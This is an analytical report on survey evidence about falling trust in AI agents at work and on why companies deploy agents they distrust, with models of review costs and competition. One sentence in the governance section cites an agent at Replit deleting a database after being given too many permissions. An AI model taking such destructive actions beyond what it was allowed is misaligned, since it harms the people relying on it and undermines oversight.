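People who have only seen an agent in a demonstration have mostly seen it succeed, and they find out what it gets wrong when they use it at work. Capgemini explained the fall in executives' trust this way. If this explanation is right, people will trust agents less after using them than before, and trust will fall most where use has grown most.

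Users often report more trust than non-users, as Capgemini and Stack Overflow both found. This may only be because disappointed people stop using a tool, so it doesn't rule out that experience lowers trust. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who uses the tool.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,400 people. In four of them, people chose whether to be paid according to their own predictions or a statistical model's. In the first experiment, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done on their degree, and the model used the same details. One group made practice predictions for 15 students and was then told the right answers. A second group saw the model's predictions for 15 students and the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice.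 Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

People's errors on this task were 15% to 29% larger than the model's, yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it. The table shows each group's confidence on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| What the group had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
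|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own predictions | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's predictions | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People with no practice had more confidence in the model than in themselves. Seeing the model's mistakes removed this difference, but seeing their own larger mistakes did little to change people's confidence in themselves. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even people who had seen the model do better were clearly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its predictions. The main result also held when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and when they chose between the model's predictions and another person's.

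Experience can therefore lower trust, but these experiments don't show that it corrects inflated expectations. People rejected a model that performed better than they did, which cost them money. If executives react to agents' mistakes in the same way, part of the fall in their trust is an overcorrection.

Later research limits this result. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which people also had more confidence in the model until they saw it make mistakes. A follow-up to those experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A clerk who can edit an agent's draft has that kind of control, but a fully autonomous agent doesn't offer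 it. Mistakes may therefore damage trust in fully autonomous agents more than in supervised ones.

A forecasting formula is also a poor stand-in for an agent. Nobody can predict a student's success perfectly, so the model was bound to make visible mistakes. Many of an agent's tasks, however, have a correct result it can reach. Participants saw at most 15 of the model's predictions before choosing, whereas an employee may work with an agent for months and see it improve.

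Comparing countries is another way to test whether trust falls as use spreads. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Seventeen of the countries had also taken part in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers asked employees in general about AI at work, so the sample included people who had tried AI and given it up. The table shows the four countries where employees' use of AI grew most and the two where their trust in AI at work, on a seven-point scale, fell most.

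| Country | Employees using AI at work, 2022 and 2024 | Trust in AI at work, 2022 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 37%, 66% | 4.1, 4.2 |
| Canada | 34%, 58% | 4.1, 3.9 |
| United Kingdom | 37%, 60% | 4.1, 4.0 |
| Australia | 36%, 59% | 4.1, 4.0 |
| Brazil | 77%, 85% | 5.2, 4.7 |
| Japan | 49%, 51% | 4.2, 3.6 |

Use grew by 29 points in the United States, where trust rose slightly, but hardly changed in Japan, where trust fell more than anywhere else. Trust at work fell by an average of 0.1 in the six countries where adoption by organisations grew most, compared with 0.3 in the six where it grew least. The explanation predicts the opposite, that trust falls more where use grows more.

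Gillespie and colleagues nevertheless suggest that trust fell overall because people became more aware of AI's limits as they used it more. In defence of that view, the countries where adoption grew least include China and India, where trust started highest and so had the most room to fall. Most of the employees who used AI used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Watching an agent pay the wrong supplier might affect people's trust more than reading a chatbot's wrong answer.

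### Weak governance causes failures, and failures reduce trust

Weak controls may allow agent failures that reduce trust (statement D). For example, an agent with too many permissions might delete a database, as happened at Replit, and the people affected would then trust agents less. Welsh makes this argument. Hale (2026), in *'The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem'*, reports a related warning that rushed deployments could be causing the distrust. If this explanation is right, trust should be higher where controls are stronger and should recover when an organisation improves them.

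In EY's December survey, organisations with fuller controls were more willing to let agents act without approval, but they may have been more willing before they put those controls in place.

Gillespie and colleagues found a similar link among the public. Of the four possible influences on trust in AI that they tested, the strongest was a combined measure of belief that laws and safeguards are adequate and that companies, governments and other institutions will use AI in the public's interest. When this measure was one standard deviation higher, trust was 0.62 standard deviations higher, allowing for the other influences. Concern about risks had a much weaker link with trust, at −0.08. The researchers warn against inferring causes, because everyone answered all the questions at the same time. Someone who likes AI may rate both AI and its safeguards generously.

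The changes over time fit this explanation less well. In the 17 countries, the average rating for the adequacy of safeguards was 4.0 out of 7 in both years, while willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0. The unchanged rating cannot explain the fall, although confidence in institutions, the other half of the measure, may have changed. The results for individual countries are mixed. In South Korea, the rating of safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0 and willingness to rely on AI held steady, as the explanation would predict. In Japan, the rating also rose, from 3.3 to 3.5, but willingness fell from 4.0 to 3.3.

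Employees' ratings of their own organisation's support for AI and its responsible use are a closer measure of a company's control over its agents than laws are. The rating rose slightly in Japan and stayed the same in Brazil, yet trust in AI at work fell most in those two countries. In the Netherlands the rating fell from 4.2 to 3.7, but trust in AI at work did not change.

McKinsey's survey raises a similar difficulty, because it found that the average maturity of AI governance was rising. Defenders of statement D can reply that deployment was rising faster, so each agent was under less control even as governance improved. Bosch and colleagues make this more precise by proposing that the trustworthiness of an organisation's AI is limited by how well the controls around it match its authority. Too little control creates danger, and too much creates needless friction. On this view, a company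 that doubles its controls while giving its agents four times the authority has become less trustworthy. The hypothesis is based on 18 interviews, and the researchers leave quantitative testing to others.

Stricter governance could also lower trust by exposing more faults. Suppose two departments use the same agent, and it makes 20 mistakes a month in each. The first department keeps no log and hears about four of them from customers. The second monitors the agent, sees all 20 and stops 15 before they take effect. Only five mistakes do damage in the second department, compared with 20 in the first, but its manager sees five times as many as the first department's manager. If she reacts like the participants who watched the statistical model, she will trust the agent less than the other manager does.

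Which effect is larger may depend on what people see. A manager who receives a list of 20 mistakes might lose confidence, while one who also learns that the controls caught 15 of them might gain it. The evidence that failures reduce trust is also mixed. In VentureBeat's July survey, organisations that had had a failure trusted automated tests less but were moving faster towards letting agents release software without review.

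A company could test statement D directly by introducing stronger controls in a randomly chosen group of departments first and in the rest later. If trust rose earlier in the first group, governance would be the likely cause.

### The question now concerns a larger delegation

Reported trust in AI agents might fall because people start to judge them on larger jobs. An agent that only sorted invoices in 2024 might be negotiating with suppliers and paying them by 2026. Suppose 70 of 100 finance managers trusted agents to sort invoices in 2024. By 2026, 85 would trust an agent to do that, but only 40 would let one negotiate and pay. If the managers are asked in both years whether they trust "AI agents", and by 2026 they have the larger job in mind, reported trust falls from 70% to 40% even though more of them trust agents to sort invoices.

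This explanation predicts that trust will rise for any fixed task while trust in agents generally falls. Even a steady result could mean that trust is growing, because people would be giving the same answer about a bigger job.

Agents have become more capable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates each test task by how long it took a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

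The exact lengths are uncertain. Early in 2026, METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests contained few very long tasks and that the human times for these were often guesses.

Progress is also slower on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Many company decisions, like test designs, are harder to check than a repair to a program.

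Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that everyday use lags far behind METR's measurements. He compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data suggested and 41 times as long as Google's. A time horizon also measures what a model can do rather than how much people let it do. In Claude Code, for instance, the typical turn stayed short while the longest turns grew.

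There is good evidence that trust depends on the size of the job. Lichtenberg (2025) reports that in a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. In April, by comparison, 27% of executives had told Capgemini that they could trust a fully autonomous agent "for enterprise use". The respondents were different and "fully" sets a higher bar, but running core processes is also a bigger job.

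The explanation fits changes over time less well. In Capgemini's surveys, trust fell for both specific tasks, and for data analysis it fell as much as trust in fully autonomous agents. Tricentis asked about one specific decision, whether to release software, and high confidence also fell. Developers' concerns about agents' accuracy and security eased between Stack Overflow's 2025 survey and April 2026, when agents were becoming much more capable and general trust should have been falling.

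The increase from one hour to 27 also cannot have caused the fall in trust between 2024 and 2025, because it came almost entirely after Capgemini's second survey. Agents did improve between the two surveys, and Capgemini's definition of an agent changed, but an argument based on those changes is much weaker.

Trust in agents for a named task might fall because the task has become more demanding while its name has stayed the same. "Analysing data" might have meant summarising a spreadsheet in 2024 and recommending which products to drop in 2025. To rule this out, a survey would need to describe the job precisely, for example paying invoices under £500 from existing suppliers, and use the same description each year.

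### Trust in AI as a whole is falling

People may be losing trust in AI generally, because of job losses, deepfakes or news of chatbots' mistakes, and their answers to questions about agents may reflect that. If so, trust should fall about as much for AI that only produces text as for agents, and about as much among people who have never used an agent as among those who have.

Gillespie and colleagues provide the broadest evidence of a general fall. The table shows the averages for the 17 countries.

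| Measure | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees whose organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |

The fieldwork for the second survey took place between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The researchers recruited people from online panels to match each country's population by age, gender and region. They surveyed different people each time and describe the changes as broad trends. KPMG helped fund the study, but the university's researchers ran it independently.

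The comparison covers AI in general, AI in healthcare and AI in human resources, so the fall in trust cannot be specific to agents. That fall also can't explain all of Capgemini's result, because willingness to rely on AI fell by nine points in about two years, while executives' trust in fully autonomous agents fell by 16 points in less than one year.

Deloitte's TrustID index allows a more direct comparison, because it measured trust in agents and in generative AI over the same months. Workers in six industries say whether they agree that their employer's AI tools are, for example, dependable and easy to understand. The score is the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree, from −100 to +100. The table combines results from two 2025 editions of Deloitte's *Workforce Trust with AI*, one covering May to July and the November edition.

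| What the score measures | May 2025 | July 2025 | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in agents, all workers | 18 | 7 | 11 | 61% |
| Trust in agents, frontline workers | 14 | 2 | 12 | 89% |
| Trust in agents, corporate workers | 26 | 15 | 11 | 44% |
| Trust in generative AI, all workers | 21 | 14 | 7 | 35% |
| Trust in the employer, all workers | 47 | 46 | 1 | 2% |

Deloitte calculates most of its relative falls from unrounded scores, so they don't exactly match the whole numbers.

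The 89% became the best-known figure. *Bridging the AI Trust Gap* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) gives it as the fall in employees' trust in agents, but the figure covers only frontline workers. A score of 14 could mean that 45% agreed with the statements and 31% disagreed, and a score of 2 that 40% agreed and 38% disagreed. In that case, only five workers in 100 would have stopped agreeing, although the 89% sounds as if nearly nine in ten had stopped trusting agents.

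A percentage fall is misleading for a score that can be zero or negative. Frontline and corporate workers' scores fell by almost the same number of points, but the frontline fall looks twice as large in percentage terms because it started from a lower score. If frontline trust had started at 2 and dropped by the same 12 points, the percentage fall would have been 600%.

The 11-point fall in trust in agents is probably not chance. With just over 1,000 frontline workers answering about agents each month, chance would rarely move the score by more than about 8 points. But trust in generative AI also fell, by 7 points among all workers. Much of the fall in trust in agents may therefore reflect a wider loss of trust in employers' AI tools, and the remaining 4 points could be chance.

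Trust in generative AI more widely fell from 24 in February to 12 in August and September, then partly recovered to 16 in October. The November edition includes no scores for agents after July, so trust in them may also have recovered somewhat since then.

The share of workers using the generative AI available to them also fell, from 79% in February to 67% in July, before rising to 70% in October. Access to it barely changed. Trust in generative AI and use of it therefore moved together in Deloitte's data, even though companies were deploying more AI at the time.

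A general decline in trust in AI would weaken statement D, because better control of agents would do little about distrust that comes from elsewhere. But that doesn't explain why people trust AI less. If they trust it less because they have used it and found its limits, as Gillespie and colleagues suggest, this explanation becomes a broader version of the first one.

### The surveys changed

Capgemini asked different executives each year, so its result may not show the "erosion of confidence" that Dataconomy (2025) described. Other surveys also changed their respondents or questions. If these changes fully explained the falls in trust, surveys that kept the same method should show no fall.

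| Survey | Reported change | Could new respondents or wording explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2024 to 2025 | 43% to 33% | At least half of it |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 to 2026 | 31% to 87% | Possibly all of it |
| Capgemini, 2024 to 2025 | 43% to 27% | Part of it |
| VentureBeat, July to August 2026 | 75% to 56% | Possibly all of it |
| Tricentis, 2025 to 2026 | 48% to 34% | Part of it |
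| Gillespie and colleagues, 2022 to 2024 | 52% to 43% | Probably little of it |
| Deloitte, May to July 2025 | 14 to 2 | Probably little of it |

The last two surveys are the hardest to explain away. Gillespie and colleagues compared only questions that had stayed the same or nearly the same, and willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries. A recruitment problem in one country could not have caused such a widespread fall. However, people may have had a different technology in mind even when the wording was the same. Someone asked about AI in 2022 might have thought of film recommendations, and in 2024 of ChatGPT.

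In Deloitte's index, workers' trust in their employer hardly changed while their trust in its AI tools fell. If the July survey had reached unhappier workers, both should have dropped. The July sample could still have included more people who disliked AI in particular, but that would have to be true of both frontline and corporate workers.

Changes to surveys should raise reported trust about as often as they lower it, so they do not explain why most of the well-known results from 2025 were falls. Selective publicity might explain it, because a company that sells governance tools has more reason to announce a fall in trust than a small rise. Capgemini, for example, seems to have published its 43% figure only once it had a lower one to compare it with. But neither publicity nor changed samples easily explains Gillespie and colleagues' result, so at least some of the decline in trust in AI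 is probably real.

| Explanation | Prediction | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Experience corrects expectations | Trust falls after use, and most where use grows most | Experiments show that seeing mistakes lowers trust, sometimes too far. Across 17 countries, trust at work fell least where adoption grew most. |
| Weak governance causes failures | More trust where controls are stronger, and recovery when they improve | EY found more willingness to delegate where controls were fuller. Trust in AI fell while ratings of safeguards stayed level. Nobody has tested recovery. |
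| The delegation has grown | Rising trust for a fixed task, falling trust in agents generally | Trust is lower for bigger jobs. But it fell for the specific tasks in Capgemini's survey, and most of the growth in METR's time horizons came later. |
| Trust in all AI is falling | Similar falls for agents and for other AI | Deloitte found falls of 11 points for agents and 7 for generative AI. The general fall is too small to explain all of Capgemini's. |
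| The surveys changed | No fall where the method stays the same | Changes explain at least half of Stack Overflow's fall in 2025. Trust still fell in the two surveys with the steadiest methods. |

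## Why organisations deploy agents they do not fully trust

A company can use an agent without trusting it with everything. It can keep the agent away from tasks where mistakes would be serious, or have someone check the agent's work. Most organisations that use agents seem to do one or the other.

### Limited delegation

*From the Edge to the Core*, by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, reports the results of a July 2025 survey of 603 Harvard Business Review readers on how far their organisations trusted agents. All the respondents had a say in their organisation's technology decisions, and all their organisations had at least considered using agents.

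| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully trusts agents to run core processes from start to finish | 6% |
| Trusts them with limited or routine tasks only | 43% |
| Trusts them for supervised uses or for complex, noncore processes | 39% |
| Does not trust them for business operations | 8% |
| Don't know | 4% |

Most respondents (88%) trusted agents with something, although the headlines reported the 6% who chose the top answer. That answer was very demanding. One of the examples in the question was "hire to retire", which covers everything from recruiting employees to their departure. A company could let agents pay half its invoices unsupervised and still not qualify for the top answer.

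About 9% of the organisations had fully deployed agents, and another 50% were piloting them or exploring uses. Even if all of the 6% that fully trusted agents had fully deployed them, about a third of the full deployers would still have lacked full trust. Lack of trust ranked only tenth among 16 challenges in adopting agents. Cybersecurity and privacy concerns ranked first, at 31%, though some who chose that answer presumably distrust agents because of them.

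Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey, according to Lichtenberg. In a foreword, Workato's chief information officer argues that companies can close the "trust gap" with enterprise orchestration, which Workato sells as a way to connect and control software. A low figure for trust suits that argument. But the survey's results were not all negative, since 72% of respondents thought the benefits of agents outweighed the risks.

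An agent can take over much of a team's work without being trusted with anything important. The software company Amplitude started with an agent that did seven simple jobs for its IT help desk, such as adding new users to online teams. A vice president there said these jobs accounted for 40% of support tickets.

Later evidence suggests that most companies still limit what agents can do without human approval. Gadgets Magazine's *Executives like AI's productivity boost, but few trust it to act* (2026) reports a survey of 1,333 senior leaders by the IT services company TCS, in which 10% of enterprises let agents carry out decisions without such approval. Similarly, Capgemini Research Institute found in 2025 that executives expected agents to run only 15% of business processes at Level 3 autonomy or above within a year, and 25% by 2028.

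### When an untrusted agent is worth using

A simple rule shows when limited delegation makes sense. Suppose a task is worth b to the company, the agent gets it wrong with probability p, and an error costs L. Without review, the average value of giving the task to the agent is:

b − pL

If a person reviews every result at a cost of r, and catches a share q of the errors, the value becomes:

b − r − (1 − q)pL

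In an invented example, an agent pays supplier invoices. Each invoice it handles saves £10 of a clerk's time (b = 10). It makes a serious mistake on 2% of invoices (p = 0.02), and each mistake costs £1,000 on average (L = 1,000). Reviewing an invoice costs £3 (r = 3).

| Review | Share of errors caught | Value per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 − 20 = −£10 |
| Careful | 90% | 10 − 3 − 2 = £5 |
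| Habitual | 30% | 10 − 3 − 14 = −£7 |

The agent is equally unreliable in all three rows. With careful review, the company is right to use it but not to trust it to work alone. Deployment can grow while trust stays low, as long as the review works. Using the agent becomes a mistake if the reviewer starts approving invoices out of habit.

In this example the company gains from the agent only if the reviewer catches more than 65% of the errors. Between 15% and 65%, review reduces the losses, but the company would do better without the agent. Below 15%, the reviewer costs more than the errors they catch would have. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer who caught invoice errors at that rate would leave the company £10.28 worse off per invoice, slightly more than it would lose with no reviewer.

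The company might not notice when careful review becomes habitual, because a high approval rate, like the 97% among Claude Code's users, is compatible with both. The problem is also slow to show in the results. With habitual review, 1.4% of the invoices go wrong, so there is about an even chance that none of the first 50 will. The company would find out sooner by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

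Some tasks don't need review. If the agent only sorts invoices into folders and a mistake costs £50 to fix, its work is worth £9 per invoice without review and £6.90 with careful review. This may be why so many organisations confine agents to routine tasks.

Nearly three-quarters of executives told Capgemini that the benefits of human oversight outweigh its costs. In terms of the rule, they believe qpL, the losses that review prevents, is larger than r. They may be right, but only if their reviewers catch enough errors.

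The rule uses average losses, so it doesn't account for the risk that one very large loss could ruin a company. It also leaves out competitors and assumes that whoever gains from the agent also pays for its mistakes.

### Competitive pressure

If a rival's agents let it cut prices, a company that waits to deploy its own may lose customers. To keep them, it might accept an agent that loses money on each task, or skip controls it would otherwise have wanted. In Capgemini's 2025 survey, 93% of respondents believed organisations that scaled agents within the next 12 months would gain an edge over their peers.

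That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures what executives believed about the market, not why their own companies deployed agents. Only 14% of their organisations had implemented any agents, so the belief had not led most of them to deploy quickly.

Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) found that 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said keeping pace with competitors and internal demand had taken priority. Trend Micro sells AI security, and its question covered all kinds of AI, not only agents. Someone who had felt such pressure only once could have answered yes.

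Some of the pressure to deploy agents comes from inside the company. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, 80% said their chief executive had ordered an AI transformation, but only 11% felt fully ready for the number of agents they expected within a year. In a survey by the AI company Writer, cited by CIO Dive, 61% of executives feared losing their job if they failed to lead their organisation through the change to AI. Consultants add to the pressure. Bain & Company's *State of the Art of Agentic AI Transformation* (2025) tells companies to "keep up the pace" and warns that "falling further behind is dangerous."

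Competition can push companies into a result that none of them wants. Suppose two rivals can each deploy agents now with weak controls or wait until better controls are ready. Deploying now costs a company £3 million in failures. If only one deploys now, it also takes £5 million of business from the other. The table shows the first company's gain or loss in millions of pounds.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys now |
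|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 0 | −5 |
| Company deploys now | +2 | −3 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is £2 million better off deploying now. The rival is in the same position, so both deploy and each loses £3 million, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited.

This only works if the edge is worth more than the failures cost. If the failures cost £6 million instead of £3 million, waiting would be better whatever the rival did. Bayiates, writing for Deloitte, similarly objects that rushing to deploy agents before governance is in place would probably cancel the competitive advantage.

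The advantage may also be smaller than companies expect. Among Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' respondents, 67% expected agents to improve productivity or efficiency and 62% expected cost savings. Of those already using or piloting agents, 40% had improved productivity or efficiency and 33% had cut costs. But most of these organisations were still running pilots or exploring uses, so more benefits may come later.

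Companies can also hold back. In the same survey, 10% had considered agents and chosen not to go ahead. *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) interprets the fall in KPMG's deployment figure from 42% to 26% as companies pulling back after discovering how complicated scaling was. That would be good evidence that companies can resist the pressure to deploy, but changes in KPMG's survey could explain at least part of the fall.

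### When different people decide, use and pay

Some people in a company may decide to deploy an agent that others there distrust. When an executive buys an agent, surveys count the company as a deployer even if the staff who work with the agent say they don't trust it. In Tricentis's survey, for instance, chief executives trusted AI much more than the staff who test and release software did.

Executives may not know about these doubts. The BCG Henderson Institute, the consultancy BCG's think tank, surveyed 1,400 US employees. It found that 76% of executives thought their employees were enthusiastic about adopting AI, but only 31% of employees without management duties said they were. The survey measured enthusiasm, not trust, but executives who misjudge one could easily misjudge the other.

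The two groups may also have different things at stake. Executives and technical leaders promote agents for their efficiency while security teams remain accountable for the cyber risk, according to a report by the security company Apono, described in IT Brief UK. In the decision rule, executives and technical leaders get the credit for b, while security teams answer for L. The first group could therefore favour an agent that the second would reject, even if they agreed on how often it fails. But Apono's report suggests that this tension leads to extra layers of review and narrower use of agents, so it doesn't always speed up deployment.

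Sometimes staff rely on tools that their employer doesn't trust. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. An employee who finishes a report an hour early keeps most of the benefit, while the employer would bear most of the damage if confidential data leaked.

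Senior leaders are also willing to take such risks. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. All three articles are about AI tools in general. Much of the unapproved use may involve chatbots, so it is unclear how much it adds to agent deployment.

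Many of the people who deploy agents also distrust them, so a split between groups can't be the whole explanation. Every respondent in Capgemini's 2025 survey was responsible for an agent project, yet only 27% trusted fully autonomous agents. In *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, Dayanand reports that 86% of 800 senior executives surveyed for the software company Dataiku relied on agents for daily work, but that doubts about trust were holding up the more sensitive deployments. This looks more like limited delegation than a disagreement between groups.

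### Governance takes longer to build than software takes to buy

Companies can often get agents from suppliers they already use. In Capgemini's survey, 62% of data and AI executives preferred to work with providers such as Salesforce and SAP to introduce or adapt agents already built into those providers' products. Governance takes more work, because lawyers, security staff and business managers may all have to agree on the rules. Only 16% of organisations had a strategy and a roadmap for agents and were implementing them.

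MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG's *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, based on a survey of 2,102 people in spring 2025, found that agents were spreading faster than earlier kinds of AI had. According to the press release (BCG, 2025), few organisations had the management frameworks to redesign their governance at that pace. But governance may not be unusually slow compared with other preparations for agents. In the Harvard Business Review survey, 12% of respondents considered their risk and governance controls fully ready for agents in core processes, compared with 15% for data, 15% for cybersecurity and 20% for technology infrastructure.

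Scholars have long described similar delays in law and public oversight. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn called them "cultural lag". One of his examples was compensation for injured workers, which American states began to require decades after factory machinery had made accidents common. In 1980 David Collingridge explained why such delays are hard to avoid. While a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. A company faces the same difficulty if it writes rules before it has seen agents fail, or if it waits until whole departments depend on the agents.

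A company can change its own rules much faster than a legislature can change the law, so its rules should lag less. However, some companies may be waiting for the law. In Trend Micro's survey, 41% named unclear regulation or compliance standards as a barrier.

Governance also holds deployment back. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reports that 75% of 1,667 senior AI leaders said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI. Yet most organisations in IBM's other survey said adoption was outpacing governance. Both findings can be true if companies have thorough procedures for the projects they know about and none for the rest.

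A more lasting problem with checking by hand is that the work grows with the number of agents. According to IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), organisations expect to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, up 38% from about 1,200, and each may make hundreds or thousands of decisions a day. If each agent made 200 decisions a day and a person took a minute to check each one, 1,200 agents would need 500 full-time reviewers, and 1,661 would need about 690.

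IBM recommends building controls into the software, including limits, logs and ways to stop agents. It found that organisations with such controls deployed 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance, and that organisations that embedded control in their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents. IBM, which sells AI and consulting services, warns that these associations don't prove cause. A company with thousands of agents has little choice but to automate its controls, so deploying many agents may lead to built-in controls rather than the reverse.

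### Whether the gap will last, and when to slow down

A company that limits agents to tasks where mistakes do little harm, or reviews their work properly, can keep using them for years without trusting fully autonomous agents and without having a governance gap. It has no reason to slow deployment unless its review stops working.

If companies simply take longer to set up controls than to buy software, the gap between deployment and governance is temporary. Suppose a company adds controls to each use of agents a year after that use begins. If agents are involved in 20% of its work in the first year, 40% in the second and 60% from the third onwards, then 20% of its work involves agents without controls in each of the first three years, and none does in the fourth. The rise in McKinsey's average maturity score fits this explanation. But if the company keeps giving agents new kinds of work,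 some of that work will always lack controls.

A company in this position should delay new uses where mistakes are expensive, but need not delay the others. Whether to stop an agent that is already running depends on whether it is losing money. If the company with the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices a month with habitual review, it loses £7,000 a month, so stopping for three months to fix the review would save £21,000. If its reviewers were already catching 75% of errors, the agent would be earning £2,000 a month. Stopping for three months would then cost £6,000, so it would be better to improve the review while the agent kept running.

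Competitive pressure keeps companies deploying agents they do not fully trust for as long as the advantage of deploying early outweighs the harm that failures do to them. A company that slows down alone gives up that advantage, so it has reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals. But it should first check that the advantage is real. In the Harvard Business Review survey, 43% of the organisations most ready for agents had achieved cost savings, compared with 20% of the least ready. Readiness included governance, so time spent on controls may not be wasted even when rivals are deploying quickly, though well-run companies may simply be better at both governance and cutting costs.

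The split between those who gain and those who bear the losses could last indefinitely, because time alone doesn't shift the losses to those who gain. Slowing official projects might even make matters worse if staff turned to unapproved tools instead. The company would do more good by changing who is responsible, for example by charging the cost of an agent's failures to the department that chose it. It could also make approved tools easier to get. Chris Pesola, chief information officer of the engineering company Roush, told IBM that the aim with unapproved technology is not to eliminate it but "to create visibility and a partnership", so that teams can get help without slowing down.
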